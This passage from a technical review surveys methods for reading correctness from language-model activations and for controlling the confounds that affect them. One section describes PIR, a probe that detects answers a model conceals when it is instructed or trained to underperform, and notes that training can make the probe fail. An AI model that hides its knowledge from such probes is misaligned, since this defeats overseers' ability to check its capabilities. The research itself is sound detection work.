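With clustering, the balance of answers also matters within each cluster. If the clusters correspond to topics and nearly all the answers on one topic are "yes", centring within that cluster would remove most of its truth signal. Laurito and colleagues did not test this, and they designed their random words to be independent of the labels.

### CCS as an eigenproblem

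Schouten and Bloem keep the ordinary centring and replace the two losses. What matters, they argue, is *relative* consistency. The "yes" and "no" readings should cancel when added, and they should also be large enough for the cancelling to mean something. One version of their method looks for the direction $v$, of length 1, that makes the following sum as negative as possible:

$$s(v) = \sum_i (v \cdot \tilde{h}_{i,\text{yes}})(v \cdot \tilde{h}_{i,\text{no}}).$$

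Each product is strongly negative when a pair's readings are large and opposite, near zero when they are small, and positive when an item effect gives both the same sign. For the four items in the table near the start of this section, the products are 1.25, −0.75, −0.75 and 1.25, which sum to 1. Without the item effects, each product would be −1 and the sum −4, so that direction would score well under the method.

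Finding the best $v$ is an eigenvalue problem, a standard linear algebra calculation with an exact solution. It needs no random starting weights and returns a list of perpendicular directions, each with a score. Schouten and Bloem compared this method with 30 runs of CCS on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B.

| Dataset and read position | CCS, worst to best run | PCA | Eigenproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations, full stop | 98–99% | 51% | 99% |
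| EntailmentBank (inference), full stop | 48–94% | 86% | 89% |
| SNLI (inference), answer token | 49–90% | 77% | 82% |
| COPA (cause and effect), answer token | 51–68% | 54% | 53% |

The eigenproblem matched CCS where CCS was reliable, and usually performed between CCS's worst and best runs where CCS results varied. It improves stability and diagnosis more than accuracy.

COPA illustrates the diagnosis. Each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and the forced answer is "1" or "2". The best-scoring direction barely distinguished right choices from wrong ones. Schouten and Bloem examined the items with the most extreme readings and found that the direction followed sentiment. In one item, for example, the guests might go hungry or be gracious after a host has served dinner, and the direction separated the unpleasant option from the pleasant one. The second-ranked direction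 predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best CCS run.

This case supports Farquhar and colleagues' warning better than "Banana" does, because nobody had planted sentiment in COPA to mislead a probe. There was also a hint of the problem in the scores, where two directions stood out instead of the one expected from a clean dataset. But Schouten and Bloem needed the labels to tell which of the two was truth.

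They also used the method to separate truth from negation. For each city they used four statements, which named the right or the wrong country, with or without "not". The best direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the city and country matched, ignoring the "not", and the third by whether they contained "not". This agrees with what Bürger and colleagues found earlier, that one part of the truth signal reverses when a statement is negated.

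### Forced pairs with known answers

Most of these difficulties come from trying to find the truth direction from unlabelled pairs. A researcher who uses forced answers as a control can avoid this by including questions with known answers, and a fairly small number is enough to expose a direction unrelated to truth. Such a direction would get 15 or more of 20 balanced questions right only about 4% of the time, even if the researcher chose whichever sign scored better. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that contrasting activations may still be useful for interpretability even though the unsupervised methods fall short.

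Known answers don't help if the distracting feature usually agrees with them. If Alice is right about 90% of the reviews, a readout that follows Alice's opinion will score 90%. Only the reviews she gets wrong can show whether the readout follows her opinion or the truth, so the researcher should report accuracy on these separately, or score the readout against her opinion as well as the truth. The same applies to sentiment in COPA and to any other feature the researcher can name in advance.

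Negated statements are a particularly easy way to run this kind of test. A readout that only detects whether the city and the country match is right on every affirmative statement and wrong on every negated one, so it would get a perfect score on a test set without negation.

Random directions, scored with the same choice of sign, provide a baseline for how much accuracy comes from the separation in the data alone. The averages used for centring can come from a balanced set of labelled questions, because the questions under study may nearly all have the same answer. Those averages transfer only if the answer words have about the same effect in both sets, and the "Banana" experiment shows that a single added word can change that effect.

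## Ranking candidates by the model's internal states

Researchers who know the answers to a few dozen questions don't need to search for a consistent direction, because they can calculate one. For each question, they force the correct candidate and the wrong ones, record the activation at the last token of each, and subtract the average wrong activation from the correct one. Averaging these differences over $N$ questions gives the direction

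$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\left(h_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k_q-1}\sum_{j \neq c} h_{q,j}\right),$$

where $h_{q,j}$ is the activation for candidate $j$ of question $q$, $c$ is the correct candidate, and $k_q$ is the number of candidates. On a new question, each candidate's score is its projection onto this direction, and the highest score wins:

$$r_j = w \cdot h_j.$$

Ranking removes the item effect without a further subtraction. Suppose three candidates score 5, 3 and 2 on one question, and 1, −1 and −2 on another. Their order is the same on both questions, but a fixed threshold of 1.5 would mark all the candidates as true on the first and false on the second.

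A candidate's score can still depend on the candidate itself. Centring corrects for this with "yes" and "no", but a name such as "Volvo Buses" may be a candidate for only one question, so there is no average across questions to subtract. If the name's length or familiarity raises its score, the ranking will reflect that too.

### Correct answers and answers in general

The direction has to come from comparing correct answers with wrong ones. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared correct answers with wrong ones and also with a blank. They placed each candidate after "Answer:", scaled its last-token activation to length 1, and calculated a direction from each comparison using 50 questions. They then used these directions to rank the candidates on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options.

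| Model | Mean log-probability per token | Correct minus blank | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The direction from the blank was far more consistent across questions, but it ranked candidates worse than likelihood did. It mostly captured the change that any answer makes to the activation, which Armstrong and colleagues call "answer-ness". Right and wrong answers share that change, so subtracting the wrong answers' activations removes it.

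Larger models also improved with the correct-minus-wrong direction. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 48% to 80% and Llama-3.1-8B from 46% to 59%. On TruthfulQA, a direction calculated from 50 of its questions scored between about 72% and 81% across the five models, while likelihood scored between 29% and 40%. Using 100 questions instead of 50 did not consistently improve the scores, and a fitted probe did about equally well.

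Armstrong and colleagues use a baseline that scores the text of each answer without showing the model the list of options. Competition between different wordings of the same answer can lower such a score, and a model that sees four options and picks a letter may do much better. The gap between this baseline and the ranking by internal states shows a weakness in one way of scoring. It doesn't establish what the model would say, so their suggestion that models represent the correct answer but fail to output it goes too far.

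The ARC direction also transferred poorly to some tasks. On TruthfulQA, it beat likelihood by only 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models, compared with 38 to 45 points for TruthfulQA's own direction. TruthfulQA's wrong answers often repeat popular misconceptions, so its direction may partly detect how such answers sound. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible continuation of a text, the ARC direction scored 11 to 27 points lower than likelihood.

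Armstrong and colleagues explain this by the angles between directions. In most models, the directions for ARC, TruthfulQA and the biology questions in MMLU were nearly perpendicular, which they take as evidence that the models represent different kinds of correctness separately. But in their transfer tests on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC direction improved accuracy on MMLU biology by 20 points, whereas the biology direction brought no improvement. MMLU typically supplied only 10 to 30 questions per subject for calculating a direction, so the biology direction may have been mostly noise, which would make it nearly perpendicular to almost any other direction.

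Ranking the model's own generated answers did not help. For each TriviaQA question, the model generated five answers and the ARC direction picked one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding, although always choosing the best of the five would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format, because the generated answers could be long sentences while the ARC answers were short. The change of dataset may also have contributed.

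### Letting many small readings vote

A method called TruthV ranks candidates without calculating a direction. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, start from the fact that the MLP in each layer adds up a large number of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(u) = \sum_i k_i v_i.$$

The vectors $v_i$ are fixed, but the coefficients $k_i$ depend on the text. TruthV appends each candidate to the question and records every coefficient at the last token. It uses 30 labelled questions to select the 0.1% of coefficients that are most often highest for the correct candidate. On a new question, each selected coefficient counts as one vote for the candidate that gives it the highest value. A version that uses the lowest value for both selection and voting works almost as well.

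Across ten multiple-choice datasets, TruthV averaged 58% to 70% on four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, while likelihood averaged 41% to 49%. NoVo, an earlier method that compares the sizes of attention outputs, averaged 52% to 63%. Gemma-2-9B reached 78% with TruthV. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, which has two options, however, Llama-2-7B scored 53.7% with TruthV and 55.7% with likelihood.

Thirty questions are very few for choosing among so many coefficients. If a model had 300,000 coefficients and each was no better than chance, about 50 would still pick the right answer on at least 25 of 30 two-option questions. More labels can therefore help a great deal. On QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, using the whole training set raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 50% to 72%.

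Liu, Huang and colleagues also applied TruthV to forced "Yes" and "No" labels on the HaluEval benchmark. Each input contained a task and a response, and the label stated whether the response was free of invented content. With Qwen3-4B, TruthV averaged 81%, compared with 51% for likelihood. TruthV does not subtract an average for each word, but its selection step has a similar effect. A coefficient that is always higher for "Yes" gets only half of a balanced set right, so it is unlikely to be selected.

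The problem with thresholds occurred in practice on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics. For the most accurate coefficient, the values for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily when pooled over all questions. Within a question, however, the right answer tended to have the higher value, so the overlap came from differences between questions (item effects).

### Knowledge as a ranking

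Gekhman and colleagues use ranking to define what it means for a model to know a fact. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers, including different wordings, and $B$ the set of plausible wrong ones. If $S$ is a method of scoring answers, the model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\right].$$

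The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means perfect knowledge by that score. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

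Gekhman and colleagues compared a linear probe, applied to the activation after a forced answer, with three external scores: the answer's probability, its length-normalised probability, and P(True). P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the label for "correct" when prompted to judge a proposed answer, renormalised over the labels for "correct" and "incorrect".

They give the example "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

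| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Judged correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but its highest output is below 0.5. Used as a true-or-false classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5, it would have labeled every candidate false, including the two correct ones.

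The main experiment used questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The candidates for each question were the model's greedy answer, 1,000 sampled answers, and the dataset's answer if the model had not sampled it. Qwen2.5-14B labelled the answers as correct or wrong, with over 99% accuracy according to a human check.

Gekhman and colleagues chose the probe's training examples to avoid two shortcuts. If researchers invent the wrong answers, the model usually assigns them low probability, and the probe may learn likelihood instead of correctness. If the examples are an unselected set of the model's own answers, most correct ones come from questions it can answer and most wrong ones from questions it can't. The probe may then learn to recognise questions the model can answer, which doesn't help rank answers to the same question. They therefore took 2,000 questions that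 the model had answered correctly and paired each correct answer with a wrong one, sampled from the model at a setting that makes unlikely words more common.

The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B or Gemma-2-9B) and type of fact. The best external score always came from having the model judge each answer. The probe's relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

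In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the candidate answers perfectly ($K = 1$) even though none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the dataset's answer a probability below 0.01.

The advantage is much smaller for picking a single answer. Greedy decoding was correct on 21.2% of questions. Choosing the most probable sampled answer gave 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest gave 23.7%, although the samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions. $K$ counts every pair, so it can rise greatly when correct answers move up the list, even if none reaches the top. Adding the dataset's answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but that requires someone to supply the right answer.

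The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from 2,000 labelled pairs and the external scores used no labels. The definition requires an internal score to beat every possible external one, but the comparison included only three, all untrained. The probe might also have learned something about the form of an answer. Its correct training examples all matched the dataset's spelling, as did the answers that researchers added to the candidate lists, and the unusual sampling setting may have made the wrong training examples look odd.

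### Why internal and external scores disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues asked in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), before Gekhman and colleagues defined hidden knowledge, whether a gap between a model's internal states and its output means that the model "lies". They tested GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), comparing the answer each model preferred with the one favoured by a linear probe on forced answers. For "Is Sting a police officer?", a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.2, while the probe favours "no".

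They divided the disagreements between the model and the probe by how confident each was. In *confabulation*, the model is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. In *heterogeneity*, each does better on different questions. They use "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, but they do not claim that the model intends to mislead anyone.

Confident disagreements were rare on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and SciQ, a set of science questions. They were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probe also made many confident errors. The models' preferences on CREAK were near chance, at about 51% and 50%. Liu, Casper and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the result.

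A weighted average of the probe's probabilities and the model's output probabilities outperformed the probe alone in four of six cases. On SciQ, GPT-J's output probabilities were 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6%, and the combination 90.5%. The output probabilities therefore contained useful information that the linear probe had missed, so the probe did not simply have access to a better version of the model's knowledge.

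Training also explains part of the probe's lead. When Liu, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its preferences beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. This comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, which can change much more than a probe can, but it still gives a reason to doubt that all of the 40% gap in *Inside-Out* is knowledge that the outputs cannot express.

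### Recognising an answer the model conceals

A model may also give a wrong answer because someone has instructed or trained it to. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, a September 2026 preprint by Hiskias Dingeto, adapts the Concealed Information Test, a police technique, to this case. In the police test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. Dingeto's version, Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), looks for the answer option that stands out in the model's activations.

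PIR uses the formula for $w$ at the start of this section. Its main form lists all the options in one prompt and reads the activation at the last token of each option in a single run, without forcing an answer. The activation for a later option can therefore depend on earlier options, which cannot happen when each candidate has its own run.

Dingeto tested eight models from five families on multiple-choice questions, instructing them to answer against what they knew. A question counted as known only if the model normally answered it correctly in every rotation of the options. PIR found the correct option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 on known questions, but only 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models did not know (chance is 0.25). In gemma-2-9b, the signal peaked at layer 24 of 43 and almost disappeared near the output. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that the best layers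 were 56% to 70% of the way through the models.

PIR also worked on models trained, rather than instructed, to conceal answers. It reached 0.85 on a model that Dingeto trained to underperform and 0.93 on one that other researchers locked with a password. After a procedure meant to erase knowledge, accuracy on gemma-2-9b fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. However, training a model specifically to hide this signal can make PIR fail without removing the model's ability to answer.

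#### Reading the belief or the output

A probe can seem to find a concealed answer when it has only detected the lie. If a question has two options and the model always chooses the wrong one, the correct option is always the other one. A probe fitted and tested on such answers scored 0.985 by taking the model's output and selecting the other option.

To rule this out, Dingeto fitted the readout on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. In honest answers, the output and the correct option are the same, so a probe that follows the output will choose the lie when the model conceals. The two-option probe fell to chance, while PIR still worked, though the preprint gives no score for PIR on this test. The fall to chance is slightly odd, because a probe that only followed the output would score close to zero. Perhaps the two-option probe's signal did not carry over from honest answers.

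Having four options also limits the shortcut. A readout that predicts which wrong option the model will choose can eliminate only that one, and guessing among the other three would be right a third of the time. The accuracies of 0.70 to 0.87 are far above one third.

Dingeto then added a multiple of the recognition direction to the activations at a wrong option's tokens to see whether the model would choose that option. Gemma-2-9b did so in 18.9% of cases, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that the model uses to score the option's letter had no effect. In phi-4, adding the recognition direction led the model to choose the wrong option in 12.2% of cases. This is good evidence that the direction can influence an answer, but Dingeto could not show that it is necessary. The experiment also used listed options, so it does not show that the effect would occur with forced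 ones.

#### The answer key

Dingeto calls PIR "reference-free" because it requires neither a separate honest model nor statements labelled true or false. But it does require an answer key, because the formula uses questions that the model answered correctly. A short key is enough, since ten questions gave an accuracy of 0.82 on gemma-2-9b.

The variant based on the direction of greatest variation scored 0.812 on MMLU, close to the labelled direction's 0.825, though labels still helped to choose which component to use. Both directions transferred more easily than Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest. A direction from WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, reached 0.815 on MMLU and 0.900 on ARC. WMDP, MMLU and ARC are all multiple-choice exams, so this doesn't contradict the poor transfer to TruthfulQA.

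#### Candidates without a list

The free-form version of PIR does force answers. It collects the distinct answers the model generates when it is encouraged to answer well and when it may be concealing something. It places each answer after "Answer:" in a separate text and reads the model's internal state at the last token.

On TriviaQA questions where an honest model had produced both correct and wrong answers, this version picked a correct one 71% of the time. Chance was 42%, a text-only baseline reached 54%, and the model's most consistent answer was right 56% of the time. For a model trained to underperform, PIR reached 74% and the text-only baseline 68%, so the activations added little.

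Some candidate always ranks first, even if the model knows none of the answers. For multiple-choice questions, Dingeto flags concealment using the highest score minus the score of the option the model chose. This difference worked poorly for free-form questions because some candidate nearly always stood out. Dingeto therefore used the highest score alone, the *peak score* $\max_j r_j$, assuming that it is high only when the model strongly recognises a candidate. The peak score was higher for a concealed answer than for an unknown one in 77.6% of random pairings.

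But comparing peak scores across questions brings back the item effect. In the example with three candidates, the peaks are 5 and 1, although both questions have the same ranking and score gaps. A familiar topic could raise every candidate's score and look like concealed knowledge. Subtracting the average score of the question's candidates would remove that effect but make the result depend on which wrong answers the model generated.

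## Checking that the difference is not produced by the words themselves

Two forced runs use the same question but different supplied answers, so any property of the answers can produce a difference between the runs. The cause might be the words themselves, their style or length, or how improbable they were under the model. It might also be whether the model would classify the answer as correct, which often matches whether it is correct and is easy to mistake for it. Each explanation has a control that can test for it.

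### Word identity

At the embedding layer, a token's activation depends only on which token it is. If a readout separates correct answers from wrong ones at this layer, it has learned which words tend to be correct. In a yes-or-no experiment, the highest accuracy it can reach this way depends on how often "Yes" is the correct answer. If "Yes" is correct for 70% of the questions, a readout that labels every "Yes" true and every "No" false is right for 70% of the forced answers. If the questions are balanced, it is right for 50%.

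The effect can be much larger when the answers vary from problem to problem. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) looked for an activation direction that controls when a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model stops working on a mathematics problem. They first compared the answer tokens in correct and incorrect solutions. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.955 at the embedding layer and stayed near 0.95 through all 28 layers. They rejected this direction because later layers did no better than the embedding layer, which suggests that it detected surface features.

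The direction that Jayabahu and Adeleke kept compares positions within a single correct solution, before and after the point where the probability of the right answer's first token settles at 0.9 or more. Its AUROC was 0.573 at the embedding layer and 0.758 at layer 18, so most of this signal depended on the model's computation. The AUROC measures how well the direction separates late positions from early ones, and they point out that it does not measure correctness.

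How they split the data may explain the 0.955. Each problem had eight solutions, and for the direction they kept, they held out individual solutions instead of whole problems. If they did the same for the rejected direction, the correct answer to a problem, say 42, would appear as correct in both the training data and the held-out data. Recognising the token would then be enough to get a high score. Holding out whole problems prevents this.

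The embedding-layer test is useless at a full stop that the answers share, because the token's embedding is the same after each answer and the score must be at chance. A researcher who reads activations there needs a control that changes the words.

One option is to force arbitrary words. Suppose a readout gives 4 for "Yes" and 1 for "No" after the question about cats. If "Table" and "Seven" also give about 1, there is no evidence that the model specifically rejects "No". If arbitrary words give anything from −3 to 5, the gap of 3 between "Yes" and "No" is unremarkable. Marín's claim that models suppress the correct answer needed this control. Several arbitrary words are better than one, because each has its own effect on the reading. But arbitrary words are much less probable than either real answer, so the control cannot separate the effect of falsity from that of unexpectedness.

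Codewords give a cleaner comparison. In half of the runs, the prompt defines "zib" as yes and "dax" as no, and in the other half it reverses them. Suppose the reading is 3 higher for "zib" than for "dax" regardless of meaning, and 2 higher for whichever word means yes. The reading for yes minus the reading for no is then 3 + 2 = 5 under the first code and −3 + 2 = −1 under the second. These average to 2, so the effect of the codewords cancels. The average still combines the effect of affirming something with the effect of giving a fitting answer, and it is meaningful only if the model follows the code.

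Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, changed what the answer letters meant after fitting a direction. They used NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation, and their prompt listed these as options A, B and C. They compared activations for matched situations just before the answer to get directions pointing, for example, from "taboo" to "expected". They then froze each direction, reassigned the letters, and added the direction to the model's activations on new items. A direction for "expected" should make the model more likely to choose whichever letter now means "expected".

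| Meanings of A, B and C | Change in favour of the original letter | Change in favour of the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as fitted) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The numbers are changes in log-likelihood margin, averaged over four models, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length. The original letter gained more than the intended meaning under every new code. In the last two rows, the direction pushed the model slightly away from the meaning that Gao and colleagues had fitted it to favour. Neither effect was visible under the original code.

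The direction was closer to "third option" than to the token "C". When the options were X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, it favoured the identifier in the same place in the sequence, even after the researchers reordered the rows on the page. The result varied with the task. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of moral judgements about actions, the directions followed the meaning more than the letter.

Gao and colleagues read the activation before the model answered, so a forced word could not affect it. But the model had already seen the lettered options, so the activation could represent the letter the model was about to produce. Reading early therefore removes the effect of the answer word only if the activation does not already represent that word.

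### Answer text without the question

Balancing "Yes" and "No" is easy, but longer answers differ in many ways at once. Wrong answers may be shorter, more confident or more like the work of a chatbot. A researcher can measure this by forcing the same answers without their questions. For a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $b$ to question $q$, the part of the difference that depends on the question is

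$$D = [r(q,a) - r(q,b)] - [r(a) - r(b)].$$

If the readings are 5 and 2 with the question and 4 and 2 without it, the difference falls from 3 to 2 when the question is removed, so $D$ is 1. The subtraction is only approximate, because removing the question also changes how the model processes the answer.

Magata and Shimomura carried out such an audit in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* (ICML 2026). They studied systems that retrieve documents before answering, and probes meant to detect answers the documents do not support. They forced each answer alone, then with its question, and then with both the question and the documents.

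On PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about long financial documents, one probe reached an AUPRC of 0.97 when the documents, question and answer were all included. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and its chance level is the share of positive examples. The answer text alone accounted for 80.6% of the score above chance. If half the answers were positive, chance would be 0.5 and the answer text alone would score about 0.88. The documents and question contributed something, but much less than the 0.97 suggests.

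The source of the wrong answers seems to matter. When Gemini-2.5-flash was prompted to write them, the answer-only probe nearly matched the full version. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote both the true and the false answers, the answer text was much less informative, and adding the question helped modestly but consistently.

Magata and Shimomura also fitted probes to shuffled labels and to hashed answers. Shuffling assigns "correct" and "wrong" at random, so if a probe still does well, the cause must be chance or an error in the test. Hashing replaces the natural wording with a meaningless code, so any signal that remains cannot come from the wording. These controls indicated that the answer-only signal came from the natural sequence of words and not from a simple leak in the processing.

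Shuffling the labels is a weak control on its own. Suppose correct answers are always longer and a probe detects only length. Shuffling breaks the link between length and the label, so the probe's accuracy falls to chance and the original score looks genuine. The control rules out a meaningless score but does not identify what the probe measured.

Another baseline is a classifier that never uses the language model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) fits one to short word sequences and compares it with the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023. The classifier scored close to chance on most of their datasets. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish-English translations, it scored 0.49, while probes on models with 13 and 70 billion parameters both scored 0.97. This is good evidence that those probes detected more than wording.

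The wording classifier scored 0.00 when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, perhaps because it learned which numbers appear in true statements, and changing the relation reverses the answer. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.07, almost the same as wording alone, while the larger model's probe reached 0.55. Averaging the two transfer tests would have hidden this failure.

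The way a benchmark presents its answers can also produce a strong text baseline. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods of detecting false answers. On HaluEval, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer had an AUROC of 0.98 without activations. One activation probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model generated its own answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the drop to "teacher-forced" benchmarks, meaning prompts that contain both the correct and the false answer, which is different from forcing one answer per run. Their overlap measure requires the reference answer, so its 0.98 does not carry over to a design where the model never receives that answer. The drop to 0.62 could also have another cause, since a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than false answers someone else wrote.

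### How unexpected the answer is

Language models learn by predicting text, so the activation after an answer probably reflects how well the model predicted that answer. True answers are often more predictable than false ones, so a readout that measures only surprise could pass every control so far, because surprise depends on the question and can't be determined from the answer text alone. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes "may track coherence or likelihood rather than 'belief'".

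The simplest check is to compare the readout with the candidate's log-probability, which the forced run provides anyway. A regression can remove the part of the reading that log-probability and length predict:

$$r = \alpha + \beta \log P(a \mid q) + \gamma n + \varepsilon.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and the remainder $\varepsilon$ becomes the new score. If $\varepsilon$ still separates true answers from false ones, linear effects of likelihood and length cannot fully explain the difference, but a nonlinear effect could remain in $\varepsilon$. If true answers in the dataset are nearly always more probable than false ones, the regression may also remove most of the truth signal along with the effect of likelihood.

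Pairs in which the model gives the false answer a higher probability are a sharper test of whether a readout tracks truth or likelihood. Suppose a model rates "Sydney" as more probable than "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. A readout of likelihood would score Sydney higher, while a readout of truth would score Canberra higher, provided that the model represents the right answer. The researcher should fit the probe on ordinary pairs and keep the pairs with a more probable false answer for testing, because a probe fitted only on the latter could succeed by favoring the less probable answer.

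Existing results suggest that probes measure more than likelihood. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests on TruthfulQA with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the answer's mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.51. A classifier using several statistics of the token probabilities, including their minimum and variance, reached 0.62, and a linear probe on one layer reached 0.75. But word overlap reached 0.69, so the probe outperformed it by much less than it outperformed the likelihood measures.

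Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes ranked first a correct answer to which the model assigned a very low probability. This is also evidence against likelihood as a full explanation, although the probe may have relied partly on the form of the answers. Ding and Zhang's probe worked on stories that contradict common sense, but it used activations from the end of the prompt, so it did not measure how the model responded to a supplied answer.

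Researchers have separated grammaticality from probability more cleanly than they have separated truth from probability. "The teapot repaired the lawyer" is grammatical but improbable. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes fitted on plausible sentences lost an average of only 1.06 percentage points of accuracy when tested on implausible ones. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probe scores correlated only moderately with sentence probability and predicted grammaticality better than probability did. Truth is harder to separate from probability because what is true and what people usually write overlap so much.

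None of these studies is decisive for forced answers. A decisive study would force true and false candidates with matched or reversed probabilities and also control for wording.

### The model's own verdict

A model's assessment of an answer may be wrong, but a probe trained only on answers that the model assesses correctly can't distinguish the assessment from the truth. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu crossed the model's assessment with the answer's correctness. For each question, a model generated eight answers, and Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer if both occurred. In a separate prompt, Lu asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept only confident verdicts, where the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.

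| | The model endorses it | The model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Truth and verdict agree | Truth and verdict conflict |
| Wrong answer | Truth and verdict conflict | Truth and verdict agree |

A readout of truth should rank correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses, while a readout of the verdict should rank them below. Lu read the activation on the last answer token, before the question about belief, so the words "Yes" and "No" in the verdict could not affect the activation.

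Lu first tested a correctness direction built in the usual way, from the average difference between correct and incorrect answers to the same question, without using verdicts. Lu fitted it on mathematics problems and tested it on questions about film actors, then did the reverse, with four models of up to 14 billion parameters. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong but endorsed answers above correct but rejected ones, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874 for this ordering.

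To separate the two influences, Lu calculated one direction for the verdict and another for correctness. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation of a group, with the first subscript $c$ or $w$ for a correct or wrong answer and the second $e$ or $r$ for endorsed or rejected:

$$W_{\text{verdict}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{ce} - \mu_{cr}) + (\mu_{we} - \mu_{wr})\right],$$

$$W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{ce} - \mu_{we}) + (\mu_{cr} - \mu_{wr})\right].$$

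Each formula varies one factor while holding the other fixed. The table gives the AUROC on conflicts in the other domain for predicting the verdict from the verdict direction and correctness from the correctness direction.

| Model | Verdict, maths to films | Verdict, films to maths | Correctness, maths to films | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
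| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

The verdict direction transferred every time, but the correctness direction scored below chance on every transfer, usually giving the wrong answer the higher score. Even within a single domain, the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight cases, Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics.

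A direction with no information would score about 0.5, so scores below chance need an explanation. One possibility is that dividing verdicts into "endorsed" and "rejected" discards how strongly the model endorses or rejects each answer. If it endorses correct answers at 0.98 on average and wrong ones at 0.85, subtracting one group from the other leaves some endorsement in the supposed correctness direction. On the conflicts, this leftover endorsement would favour the wrong answers. The experiment would then have failed to isolate correctness, but it would not have shown that the activations contain no trace of it.

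The pattern held under several of the controls described above. After Lu removed the linear effects of response log-probability and length, the verdict direction still transferred better than the correctness direction in all eight tests. Shuffled labels and random directions did not reproduce the gap. Lu also applied the directions to forced answer letters on MMLU and TruthfulQA without refitting them. In all 16 comparisons, the verdict direction scored above 0.5 and the correctness direction scored below it. Lu then replaced "Yes" and "No" in the question about belief with X and Y, and averaged over both ways of assigning the labels. The verdict direction still transferred better in all 16 comparisons, though four of the gaps, all in MMLU sets with only 13 or 4 correct but rejected answers, were not statistically clear.

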